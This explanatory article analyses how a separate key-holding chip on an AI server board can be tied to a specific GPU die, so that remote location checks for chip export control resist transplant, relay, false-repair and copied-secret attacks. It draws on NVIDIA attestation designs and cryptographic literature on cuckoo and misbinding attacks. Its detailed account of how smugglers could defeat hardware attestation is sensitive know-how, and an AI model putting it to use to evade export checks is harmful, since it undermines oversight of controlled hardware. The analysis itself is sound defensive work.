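# Binding a Separate Key-Holding Chip to a Specific AI Processor Die

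## Why a separate chip can vouch for the wrong processor

Computers use cryptographic keys to prove their identity over a network. In some AI hardware, the key is stored inside the processor that does the computing. In other hardware, it is stored in a small separate chip on the same circuit board, called the key holder, which a competent repair workshop can separate from the processor. Hardware binding ties the key holder to one particular processor, so that the key cannot be used to prove identity unless that processor takes part. The piece of silicon that does the AI computation is called the compute die. In most AI servers, it is the core of a graphics processing unit (GPU).

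Interest in binding comes mainly from export control. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers take them there anyway. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the chief executive of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that this smuggling occurs. To check whether an exported GPU is still in the country that was supposed to receive it, a regulator can send an inspector or query the hardware over the internet. For a remote query, it matters a good deal which piece of hardware responds.

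### How a remote location check works

The verifier is the remote party that sends the questions and checks the answers. For a location check, the verifier runs a server at a known place, often called a landmark. The server generates a fresh random number (a nonce), records the time and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server records the time again and checks the signature.

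The random number rules out a recording of some earlier answer, and the signature shows that the answer came from a particular key. The elapsed time limits the distance, because no signal outruns light. If the exchange took a time *t*, the signer was at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Each millisecond of round trip allows 150 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two thirds of that speed, so a verifier who assumes fibre all the way can use 100 kilometres per millisecond, at the risk of being wrong if the operator has a faster radio link.

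Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a query to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The round trip through fibre alone takes about 3 milliseconds. If routers, detours and computation bring the total to 6, the verifier knows that the signer is within 900 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. An operator can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a quick answer is evidence that the signer is near, but the verifier can learn very little from a slow one. A small security chip may need tens of milliseconds for one signature, and every 10 milliseconds adds 1,500 kilometres to the bound. The verifier can subtract the chip's usual signing time, but only by trusting that nobody has found a way to make it sign faster.

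This calculation gives the distance to whatever signed, which is not necessarily the compute die. If the private key cannot leave the compute die, the signer and the die are in the same place, so the check locates both. If the key is in a separate key holder, the check locates only the key holder, and the verifier has to assume that the die is still next to it.

That assumption is what a transplant defeats. A transplant moves a key holder away from its original die, so that it answers for other hardware. An importer might take delivery of a server at a permitted site, sell the GPUs on to a forbidden destination, and keep the key holders at the site, attached to a decoy, meaning hardware that stands in for the die that has gone. Every challenge would still get a prompt and correctly signed reply. Nobody would have broken any cryptography or cheated the clock, and the verifier's records would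 show a chip that had never moved. (Security researchers call the general pattern, in which a genuine security chip answers for the wrong machine, a cuckoo attack.)

### Keys, certificates and measurements

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them but not make them. A valid signature shows that someone could use the private key at the time of signing, but not what else was on the circuit board.

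The verifier must also know that the public key belongs to a genuine part. It learns this from a certificate, the manufacturer's signed statement that the key belongs to a part it made. Certificates usually form a chain, in which the manufacturer's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the next certificate, and so on down to the individual device. The verifier needs to know only the root key in advance.

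Manufacturers usually want a device to prove its state as well as its identity. An attacker can alter firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip, so the device computes a hash of it, a short digest that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. The verifier compares this digest, called a measurement, with the value the manufacturer has published for good firmware. An attestation is a signed statement of identity and measurements that also includes the verifier's random number. The root of trust is the component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it does any checking. It is on-die if it lies inside the processor's package and external if it is a separate chip on the board.

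Several kinds of chip can act as key holder. A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and signs with them, like the chip in a bank card. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised security chip that also records how the machine started. It keeps this record in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Each new value is the hash of the old value joined to the latest measurement, so the final value depends on every start-up step and their order. A signed copy of these registers is called a quote.

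A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a complete small computer on the server board with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, update its firmware and read its temperatures, even when the main processors are off. This makes it an obvious place to put a tracking function. It may hold its own key or only pass on data that other chips have signed.

Two standards recur in the design of these systems. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a way of deriving a device's keys from a secret in the silicon and from measurements of the firmware that the device booted. In outline, the hardware computes

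derived secret = *F*(device secret, hash of first firmware)

with *F* a one-way function, and hides the device secret before that firmware runs. The firmware generates keys from the derived secret and can repeat the step for the next layer of software. Altered firmware ends up with different keys, which do not match the certificates. DICE ties keys to whichever chip contains the device secret. In a compute die, that is the die. In an external root of trust, it is the external root of trust, and DICE alone does nothing to connect that chip to its neighbour.

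The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a protocol that components inside a server use to query one another. One component, the requester, requests the certificate chain of another, the responder. The requester also sends a random number, and the responder returns signed measurements. The two can also set up an encrypted session.

### The GB200 switch tray

NVIDIA has documented the placement of keys in one current machine in some detail. The GB200 NVL is a rack-sized system in which many GPUs work together, and its switch trays carry the NVSwitch chips that connect them. There are no GPUs in a switch tray, so it is hardly the part that a smuggler most wants, but it is a clear example of identity kept outside the working silicon. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists these signers:

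| Where the key is | What the signature covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust for the BMC | The BMC's firmware | SPDM |
| External root of trust for the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | The FPGA's configuration | SPDM |
| External root of trust for the CPU | The CPU's start-up firmware | SPDM |
| External root of trust for each of two NVSwitches | The NVSwitch's firmware | SPDM |
| TPM on the CPU module | The operating system's boot loaders and some start-up settings | TPM quote |

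Each key has a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA's own certificate authority. The BMC gathers signed measurements from the external roots of trust, and a verifier outside the machine fetches them from the BMC over a management network (the TPM's quotes go through the CPU instead). The verifier can supply the random number, but NVIDIA's command-line tool makes this optional. If the user leaves it out, the BMC generates one, and a remote verifier then has no independent proof that the signature is recent.

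The interface also suits firmware audits better than timing measurements. A request to the BMC starts a background task, and the caller polls until it finishes. A location check that depends on millisecond timing would presumably need a more direct path to the signer.

Each protected component has two flash memories for its firmware. The external root of trust measures both, as well as the flash that holds its own code. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes the reference values that a verifier should compare with these measurements. The values cover the root of trust and the component it protects, but exclude anything specific to one unit, such as a serial number. The two NVSwitches share one set of values because they normally run the same firmware.

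A signature over flash contents therefore does not seem to show which die runs them, though NVIDIA does not discuss the point. Every correctly updated switch tray holds the same bytes. If somebody replaced an NVSwitch with another of the same model, neither the flash nor its measurement would change. If the replacement were a different kind of chip, the board might fail to start or log a fault, but the attested hash of the flash would not reveal the swap.

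Serial numbers could help a little. NVIDIA's wording implies that some measurements contain them, and a verifier with its own list of serial numbers could check these, although NVIDIA says to ignore any measurement that lacks a reference value. But a serial number is not secret, so other hardware can repeat it, while producing a signature requires the key.

### The H100: two attestations from one board

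NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, is built differently. NVIDIA keeps much of the design confidential, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, a conference talk and traffic they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and the GPU on a server with eight H100s. They report that NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses in the silicon during manufacture. The key is unique to each GPU and cannot be changed afterwards. The GPU signs its attestation report with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from identities embedded in the same silicon.

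The sources differ on which circuit does the signing. It is a security processor called SEC2 according to the patents, the Foundation Security Processor according to the conference talk, and the GPU System Processor, running software, according to an answer in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller ...*. The difference hardly matters for binding, because all three processors are on the H100 chip. Gu and colleagues also think the choice between the first two makes no difference to security.

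The board may also carry an external root of trust. According to the forum thread, this chip starts first, then authenticates and loads the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. The Foundation Security Processor checks that firmware again with code fixed in its own silicon. The external chip also controls the flash memory and any updates to it, and it provides a separate attestation of itself and the flash contents over a channel independent of the GPU's main connection. A forum answer is weaker evidence than a specification, but the division of tasks it describes matches the one NVIDIA documents for the switch tray.

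One H100 board can thus produce two genuine attestations, but they are not equally useful for locating the die. The key behind the GPU's report is inside the die, so a smuggler would have to move the die or extract the key. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package and probe inside it from their threat model, because they consider them technically hard and likely to destroy the silicon. The key behind the other report is in a separate part that a workshop can remove whole.

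The transplant problem therefore applies much less to a GPU's own fused key than to identities that belong to a board or server, tracking systems that run on the BMC, and security processors added to a GPU after its design is complete, perhaps inside a sealed enclosure. Despite this weakness, a BMC is useful because it is reachable when the GPU is idle or switched off. An added processor can serve chips built without a suitable key, or a verifier who does not want to rely on the GPU maker's closed firmware. Even a good key in the die helps only if the tracking system requests a signature from it.

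### The push to track exported chips

The United States is moving toward requiring location checks. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The quoted provisions don't specify where a signing key must sit, so a tracker on the BMC and a signature from the die might both qualify unless the department distinguishes between them.

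The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that chip-tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could certainly track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from reporting by MIT Technology Review.

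In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text of the package had not yet come out. The same day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

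The fullest recent assessment of the idea is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compare the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They prefer a central system of timed challenges of the kind described above, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. They expect timed challenges to scale better than inspectors as the number of chips grows. They think a certified third party should run the landmark servers, so that no one with a stake in the result operates the system.

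They endorse location checks with reservations. They expect the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at an expense that is "feasible but non-trivial", but warn of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A transplantable key is a particularly awkward shortcoming because it yields no lead, since a chip that has left looks exactly like the chips that stayed.

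### Which key does Fleet Intelligence use?

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for the law, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The company calls it a secure tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that shipped products are still there.

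The service depends on an agent, a program that the customer installs on each server to send readings to NVIDIA's cloud. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) dates NVIDIA's launch post to May. In that post, NVIDIA explains that the agent obtains measurements from the GPU and that these are signed "using on-device certificates based on NVIDIA root of trust". Once a day or on demand, a separate NVIDIA service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

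Neither the announcement nor the launch post identifies the signing key. A certificate contains only a public key, so the signature must come from a matching private key, and "on-device" could describe a key fused into the die or one elsewhere on the GPU's board. A key in the die is more likely, because the evidence comes from the GPU and the service uses technology from NVIDIA's confidential computing, for which the H100 signs on the die. But attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and Gu and colleagues studied the H100, so this inference assumes that the later GPUs sign the same way. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code, which should at least let outsiders see what evidence it requests.

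NVIDIA's two texts do not explain how the service establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and communications latency. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the result indicates the country in which a chip is operating. If the timed reply includes a fresh signature from the die, the service locates the die. If the agent answers the timing message by itself and the GPU signs only a daily integrity report, the service locates the server running the agent. The GPU could then be elsewhere, as long as its signatures reach the agent in time for the daily check. The public descriptions are compatible with either design.

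The service gives weaker assurance for Hopper GPUs, which it monitors but does not attest. An H100's entry in the inventory therefore depends on what software on the customer's own server reports, even though the H100 has a fused key that could be used to attest the GPU.

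## What a binding has to prove

An auditor who receives a valid signature from a tracked server will probably conclude that the right processor is at the right site. That conclusion depends on four claims: the key holder is genuine, the compute die is genuine, the auditor knows that the two belong together (usually because a factory assembled them together), and they are together now. These claims are easy to confuse, but each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

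A genuine key-holding chip doesn't prove that the die beside it is genuine. The chip's certificates and signatures stay valid whether it is next to the original die, a cheap older processor or an empty socket.

The key-holding chip and the processor die can both be genuine without having come from the same board. If a workshop swaps the dies of two servers of the same model, all four parts still have valid certificates, but each chip is paired with the wrong die.

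Two parts that left the factory together can also be far apart today. A record of their assembly stays true even if someone later ships the die abroad without the key-holding chip, because the record describes a past event.

After a legitimate repair, a server may also contain a die and a key holder that were not assembled together at the factory. A verifier that required the original assembly would reject this server. A location check depends on the parts being together now, and the factory's record is useful mainly because it identifies which die to expect.

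### The running case

A single example makes it easier to compare bindings. Board 1 carries compute die D1 and key holder K1 at site A, where export rules permit them. A smuggler takes D1 to site B, where the rules forbid it, and leaves K1 at site A with a decoy, D2. The verifier goes on sending challenges to site A. The case has five variants:

| Variant | What happens | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
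| K1 alone | K1 signs the challenge without help from any die | A check of the key holder's certificate |
| Genuine decoy | D2 is a real die of D1's model, with its own valid certificate | A check that both parts are genuine |
| Relay | D1 takes part from site B over a network link | A check that both parts took part |
| False repair | Somebody registers K1 and D2 as a new pair after a repair that never happened | A check against a list of pairs |
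| Copied secret | Hardware at site A contains a copy of D1's secret | Any check that recognises D1 by that secret |

If the genuine decoy, D2, is a working die of the same model, it is worth as much as D1, and the smuggler gains nothing by leaving it behind. The swap is profitable only if one D2 can stand in for many missing dies, or if D2 is too faulty to sell but can still prove its identity.

### The binding condition

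The verifier should accept the answer to a fresh challenge only if K1 and D1 both contributed to that answer. For a random number *N*, this can be written as

accept(*N*) ⇒ used(K1, *N*) and used(D1, *N*)

where used(*X*, *N*) means that part *X* computed something from *N*, after the verifier issued it, with a secret that only *X* holds. The condition has to name D1, because a condition that required only "a genuine die" would let D2 pass. A verifier that rejected everything would also satisfy the condition, so a useful binding must accept the intact Board 1 as well.

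The relay variant satisfies the condition because K1 and D1 both contribute, even though they are in different places. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't prove that the parts are together now, and the verifier needs a timing defence to establish that. A binding still makes smuggling harder, because D1 has to stay online at site B and take part in every check, whereas it could otherwise disappear for good.

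A copied secret violates the condition, but the verifier cannot detect this because it observes only what the secret does, not the silicon. After a false repair, the verifier enforces the condition correctly, but for K1 and D2.

### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a version of this problem for personal computers. A user, Alice, wants to know whether malware controls her PC before she gives it a secret. She uses a trusted device, such as a phone, to check a record of the software the PC started, signed by the PC's TPM. The TPM's certificate guarantees only that a public key belongs to "some TPM, not a specific TPM". Malware on the PC can therefore forward Alice's questions to a TPM in the attacker's machine, which runs approved software. That TPM reports the approved software, and Alice believes the report describes her own PC. Parno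 named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

Parno also put the argument into predicate logic. Let *C* be Alice's PC, *M* the attacker's machine and *T* the TPM inside *M*. The model contains these rules, among others:

- If a TPM is on a physically secure computer, the TPM is trustworthy. If the computer is not physically secure, the TPM is not trustworthy.
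- If a trustworthy TPM is on a computer, the computer is trustworthy. If the TPM is not trustworthy, neither is the computer.
- If a computer reports that a TPM is on it, the TPM is on it.

Malware makes *C* report that *T* is on it, so by the last rule *T* is on *C*. Alice vouches for the physical security of *C*, which makes *T* trustworthy and hence *C* trustworthy. But *T* is also on *M*, which is not physically secure, so the rules also make *T* and hence *C* untrustworthy, which is a contradiction.

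Parno blames the last rule, which accepts a computer's own report about which TPM it contains, and treats the others as part of the problem's definition. There are two candidate replacements. In one, the verifier believes that the TPM is on the computer if a secure hardwired channel connects them. The other can be written as

TrustedPerson(*p*) and PersonSaysOn(*p*, *t*, *c*) ⇒ On(*t*, *c*)

so that a trusted person *p* has to state that TPM *t* is on computer *c*.

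Parno shows that cutting the PC's network connection does not prevent this attack, even though the malware can then no longer reach the distant TPM. TPMs of this kind resist only software attacks, so an attacker who physically holds one can extract its private key and give it to the malware, which can then imitate the TPM offline. Removing the malware first would work, but the TPM check is meant to find out whether the PC has any.

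In the running case, the doubtful rule becomes "if K1 answers, D1 is beside it". Alice protects her own computer from a distant attacker, but here a smuggler owns the server and controls the building. Nobody at site A can vouch for the hardware unless an inspector visits. Parno's strongest solution is a special port wired directly to the TPM, and the easiest to deploy is a hash of the TPM's public key printed on the case. Parno's later article, *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers*, recommends the same two. Both help somebody standing at the machine but do little for a verifier in another country.

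A statement by a trusted party applies better here. Parno considers a certificate that associates a TPM with a machine, but objects that this only moves the problem to the certifier, who still has to establish which TPM is inside. A factory can do that easily while it assembles the board, but once the board has shipped, the factory has much the same difficulty as anyone else.

Rented servers have the problem too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers a customer who checks a TPM quote together with a report from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the operating system cannot read or alter. In the paper's "mix-and-match" attack, a malicious host relays the requests through the attacker's infrastructure and supplies a TPM quote that makes it look like a trusted platform. The paper concludes that both pieces of evidence must be cryptographically tied to the same physical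 platform.

### Identity misbinding

Cryptographers had found a related failure much earlier, in protocols that let two parties agree on a secret key over a public network. In the Diffie-Hellman method, party A sends a public value *g*<sup>*x*</sup>, party C sends *g*<sup>*y*</sup>, and each raises the other's value to its own secret exponent to get the same key, *g*<sup>*xy*</sup>. Suppose both parties sign the two public values to prove who they are. An attacker B who controls the network between them can replace A's name and signature with B's own, without learning the key or forging a signature. A then believes, correctly, that it shares the key with C, but C believes that it shares the key with B.

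For example, if C is a bank and A deposits an electronic coin, the attack causes the bank to credit B. It exploits the false assumption that whoever signed the public values must also hold the resulting key. The attack motivated the station-to-station protocol, which Diffie, Van Oorschot and Wiener (1992) introduced in *Authentication and authenticated key exchanges*.

Krawczyk (2003), in *SIGMA*, uses the name "identity misbinding attack" and lists three requirements for a key exchange. Each party must be able to verify the other's identity, outsiders must learn nothing about the key, and two honest parties with the same key must agree on who holds it. Krawczyk calls the last requirement consistency and notes that designers often overlook it. A transplant also violates consistency, because K1 proves its identity and no secret leaks, but the verifier is wrong about which die is on the board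 with K1.

Station-to-station encrypts the signatures with the new key, so an attacker who lacks the key cannot substitute other signatures. Krawczyk's SIGMA protocols instead have each party compute a code over its own identity that only a holder of the key can compute. Station-to-station remained vulnerable when B could register another party's public key as B's own because the certificate authority had not checked that B held the private key. A registry of dies and key holders could omit the same check, so it should probably require a fresh signature from D1 before it lists D1's key.

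Misbinding keeps recurring in new designs. *Careful with MAc-then-SIGn* (2022) analyses EDHOC, a lightweight key exchange for small connected devices. EDHOC saves space by sending short identifiers that are not unique, so a careless implementation can allow misbinding. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) considers servers that prove their identity through TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and their software through attestation. It argues that two valid proofs are not enough if they come from different endpoints. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes weak designs, in which the attestation covers only a random number, from robust ones, in which it also covers data specific to the session, such as the server's certificate.

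The same distinction applies to D1. If D1 signs *N* alone, the smuggler can present D1's signature alongside any key holder's. If D1 first authenticates the attached key holder and then signs *N* together with that key holder's identity, D1's signature is valid only alongside that key holder's. Krawczyk calls these two levels of assurance aliveness, proof that a party was active during the exchange, and peer awareness, the further guarantee that this party had begun a session with the right partner. Krawczyk regards both as optional for key agreement. When the aim is to find out whether a party is present, as in a location check, aliveness is essential and peer awareness sometimes is too.

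### When the endpoint is a physical object

The remedies for misbinding depend on every party having a name. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) studies cases in which a person identifies the parties by touching them. In Bluetooth pairing, for example, a user confirms that a phone and another device show the same six-digit code. If the other device is compromised, it can display the code of a third device in the next room. The user then approves the match, and the phone pairs with the third device. Sethi et al. built this attack with an app that imitated the pairing screen.

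The assumption under attack is that the object in the user's hand is the protocol's endpoint. Adding device names to the messages does not guarantee this, because the user does not know in advance which name is correct. Sethi and colleagues argue that an object's physical identity cannot be expressed in bits, so no protocol can send it in a message or feed it into a cryptographic function.

They confirmed this with ProVerif, a program that searches models of protocols for attacks. Their model gave each device an identifier that could label events but could not be sent over a channel. They stated the security goal as a correspondence assertion, a rule that one event may happen only if certain others happened before it. Roughly, two devices should pair only if their user intended it, unless the user or both devices are compromised. The binding condition has the same form. ProVerif found five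 types of violation. In one, called double misbinding, two honest users each try to pair a good device with a compromised one, and the two good devices end up paired with each other.

Sethi and colleagues favour asset tracking as a practical remedy for misbinding. An organisation records the identifier of every device it buys, and the user compares that record with the identifier the protocol authenticates. They point out that even strong authentication of identifiers does not prevent misbinding unless each side knows which identifier to expect.

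D1 is a physical object, but the verifier can test only a secret or a measurement that represents it. A binding therefore has to link the silicon to the secret, and the secret to an entry in someone's records. Copying the secret breaks the first link, and a false repair corrupts the records. Better cryptography in the exchange would not prevent either problem.

### The root of trust identification problem

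De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, give the general version. It is easy to verify that some root of trust performed a task, but hard to verify that the root of trust inside one particular device did so. They consider a protocol that outputs 1 if the verifier concludes that a public key *pk* came from the root of trust in device A. They require

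Pr[output 1 | *pk* came from device A] = 1 − negl(*l*)

Pr[output 1 | *pk* did not come from device A] = negl(*l*)

where *l* is a security parameter and negl(*l*) is at most 1/2<sup>*l*</sup>. The first line requires the protocol to recognise the right device, and the second requires it to reject every other. If *l* is 128, the permitted chance of error is at most about one in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

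In the obvious protocol, the verifier sends device A a random challenge and checks the signature on the reply. This works only if the verifier already knows that the key belongs to device A, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues think that is rarely the case in practice. Otherwise an "evil twin", another device of the same type, can answer instead. Connecting the verifier to device A by cable stops a nearby twin from answering directly, but malware on device A can still forward the challenge to a twin. A root of trust could refuse challenges that do not arrive by cable, but an accomplice can then connect the same kind of cable to the twin.

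The twin's root of trust is uncompromised throughout, but it cannot distinguish the exchange from a legitimate one or determine which device it is in. K1 is in the same position after a transplant. Unless K1 can authenticate the die next to it, even uncompromised firmware gives it no basis to stop signing.

Measuring distance identifies a device only if no other candidate is within range, and a data centre may have thousands. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instead use a fingerprint as the challenge. A person touches a sensor on the verifier and another on the device being identified, and only a root of trust that receives the same fingerprint can answer. If the verifier is far away, the person can bring a previously identified device to the site. An inspector could conceivably do something similar, but the method would not work for unattended racks.

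If a device has a permanent public key, one successful identification has a lasting effect. Some roots of trust instead protect privacy with short-lived keys and group signatures, which prove that a member of a group signed without revealing which one. The verifier then has to identify the device again in every session. The paper also excludes hardware attacks. Its adversary can control all the other software on device A but cannot alter the hardware, and a transplant alters the hardware. The tiny error probabilities are therefore a poor guide to the risk from an importer equipped to do a transplant, and even a permanent key does not guarantee that an earlier identification is still correct.

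### Refusing to sign or rejecting the answer

A designer can enforce the binding condition in the key holder or at the verifier. If the key holder enforces it, K1 authenticates D1 before each signature and does not sign if authentication fails. If the verifier enforces it, K1 may sign anything, but the verifier rejects any answer that lacks a contribution from D1.

The closest published example of refusal is *simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019), which builds a TPM on a phone's SIM card. An ordinary TPM is soldered to its motherboard, and designers rely on that to keep it with the right machine. A SIM card can be removed, so an attacker could insert it into a different device and feed it false measurements. In one of the paper's solutions, the card answers attestation requests only over an encrypted channel, which the phone sets up with a key that only its protected environment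 can use.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe two policies for the card. It can accept only one particular device key, so that only the intended phone can use it, or it can accept any key that the vendor has certified, so that any genuine phone with an intact boot process can use it. In the running case, the looser policy would let D2 take D1's place.

With refusal, the verifier needs no information about D1 and can keep its existing software. But the verifier has to assume that K1 holds the right identity for D1, that K1's firmware performs the check, and that nobody can extract K1's private key. A smuggler with a copy of that key could sign challenges without K1 and so bypass the check. Refusal also makes K1 less available. The SIM card cannot serve as a TPM until the phone's protected environment has started, and a K1 that depends on D1 would likewise be unable to respond whenever D1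 is off. That would lose one of the main advantages of putting a tracker on the BMC.

With rejection, the verifier can still turn away an answer made with K1's stolen key, because D1's contribution would be missing. Rejection assumes instead that D1 can produce its own evidence, that D1's secret is safe, and that the verifier knows which die to expect. It also gives the verifier more information than a refusal, which looks much like a power cut, because an incomplete answer shows which part is missing.

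*SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) describes a checker of this kind, although in its design the processor checks the security chip. A protected program on an Intel processor has to decide whether a quote comes from the TPM in its own computer. The program receives that TPM's public key in advance, stores it encrypted so that only the same processor can decrypt it, and rejects quotes from every other TPM. The paper's threat model excludes physical attacks, so the design is better evidence for the logic of the check than for its strength against a smuggler.

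*PRA-TLS* (2026) avoids this advance enrolment by having two protected programs on one machine derive the same key from that machine. One program encrypts the verifier's random number and the other decrypts it. If an attacker relays the request to another legitimate machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. K1 and D1 are separate chips with no common silicon from which to derive a key, so somebody has to give them a shared secret or record their public keys.

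Whoever has that authority can also create a false pair. Weiser and Werner suggest that system integrators enrol the TPMs, and that the protected program contain a list of the integrators it may accept. For K1 and D1, anyone who can write D1's identity into K1 or edit the verifier's list has the equivalent authority. The manufacturer is the obvious first choice to hold it, because it handles both parts before any smuggler can.

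## Recording the pairing at assembly

To record which die belongs with which key holder, the company that assembles Board 1 only has to write the fact down and sign it. The result is a pairing record, which in its shortest form is

*R* = Sign(assembler's key; identity of K1, identity of D1, date)

The value of *R* for a location check depends on whether it identifies D1 by a serial number or by a public key.

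### The Platform Certificate

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, also publishes a standard format for such records, the Platform Certificate. Version 2.1 of the specification dates from January 2026. A Platform Certificate states that a specific machine contains one or more unique roots of trust and a specific set of components. It addresses the weakness that Parno's cuckoo attack exploits, which is that a genuine TPM may not be the one in the expected machine. The TCG's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes how to check keys held in a TPM, but it does not cover how to recognise "the expected TPM in the expected device" and refers readers to the Platform Certificate for that.

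If the key holder is a TPM, the Platform Certificate refers to the TPM's endorsement certificate. The endorsement certificate authenticates the endorsement key, a key pair whose private half never leaves the TPM. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes that key as the root of the TPM's identity. A verifier can test this part of the record by sending a challenge that only the named TPM can answer.

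The format can also record the key's origin. According to *All Classes and Interfaces*, the reference pages for a certificate-making tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA), an issuer can state whether the TPM generated its endorsement key internally or received it from outside, and at which company this happened. A key that came from outside existed somewhere else first, so the verifier must also consider whether a copy was kept there.

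An issuer can use a key certificate, which contains a public key and the description of the machine, or an attribute certificate, which has no key of its own and attaches the description to an existing certificate, such as the TPM's. TCG considers an attribute certificate appropriate when the description and the key have different lifetimes. This applies to K1 and D1, because K1 keeps its endorsement key for life but may sit beside a new die after a repair. TCG provides amending "delta" certificates for such repairs.

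D1 would normally appear in the component list. In version 1.1 of the format, each entry must give the component's class, manufacturer and model. The serial number is optional, and so is a reference to the component's own certificate. From version 2 on, each entry is a list of typed facts, which NSA's *Traits* explains. A trait can hold a text string, but it can also hold a public key, a whole certificate or a reference to one. As far as the syntax goes, an issuer can therefore describe D1 in several ways, and they differ greatly in what a remote verifier can do with them:

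| Entry for D1 | What a remote verifier can test |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | Whether the server reports the right product |
| Serial number | Whether the server reports the right number |
| Public key | Whether something can sign with D1's private key |
| Reference to D1's own certificate | The same, if that certificate contains D1's key |

Version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) introduced references to components' certificates so that issuers could build a tree of certificates. The maker of a GPU board could issue one certificate for key-holding chip K1 and processor die D1, and the server manufacturer could refer to it in a certificate for the whole machine. The reference can contain a hash of the board certificate's signature, or the certificate's serial number and issuer's name.

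Version 1.1 identified a machine by its serial number and its TPM's endorsement certificates. Version 2.1 also allows other roots of trust, including DICE-based ones, so K1 need not be a TPM. A compute die with its own DICE key could presumably be listed both as a component and as a second root of trust.

In practice, an issuer may use the weaker options. NSA's *Tutorial* on describing a full platform works through a certificate for an Asus laptop. The certificate refers to the TPM's endorsement certificate, but it identifies the laptop and its listed components only by text strings such as makers' names and model numbers. With this certificate, a verifier can challenge the TPM but not the other listed parts.

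Those strings often come from the machine's own firmware. NSA's *Glossary* describes SMBIOS, a set of tables that the firmware fills in, as a common source of component identities. TCG's component registries let the issuer state how it collected each item, for instance from SMBIOS or over PCIe, the connection that most GPUs use. This helps a verifier compare values collected the same way, but somebody still has to read the data again on the machine under test.

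### Serial numbers and public keys in the running case

Suppose Board 1's certificate lists D1 by serial number. The verifier challenges K1, gets a correct answer, and then asks the server which GPU it contains. The smuggler owns the server and controls the software that replies. That software can report D1's number even when D2 has replaced D1 or the socket is empty. The smuggler can therefore pass the check by leaving K1 behind, without a relay, a false repair or a copied secret.

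An inspector at site A could read the printed serial number instead. This is better evidence, since the inspector would at least notice an empty socket, but the number identifies only the label or the part that carries it. A label on a heat sink or the circuit board may stay behind when someone removes the die. Serial numbers are still useful for catching warehouse mix-ups and thefts by people who don't falsify anything.

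Now suppose that the certificate lists D1's public key. If the verifier checks only the assembler's signature on the certificate, the result is no better, because the certificate is a file that can stay behind with K1. TCG classes a Platform Certificate as an endorsement, which a verifier uses to evaluate evidence from the device, so the verifier still needs that evidence.

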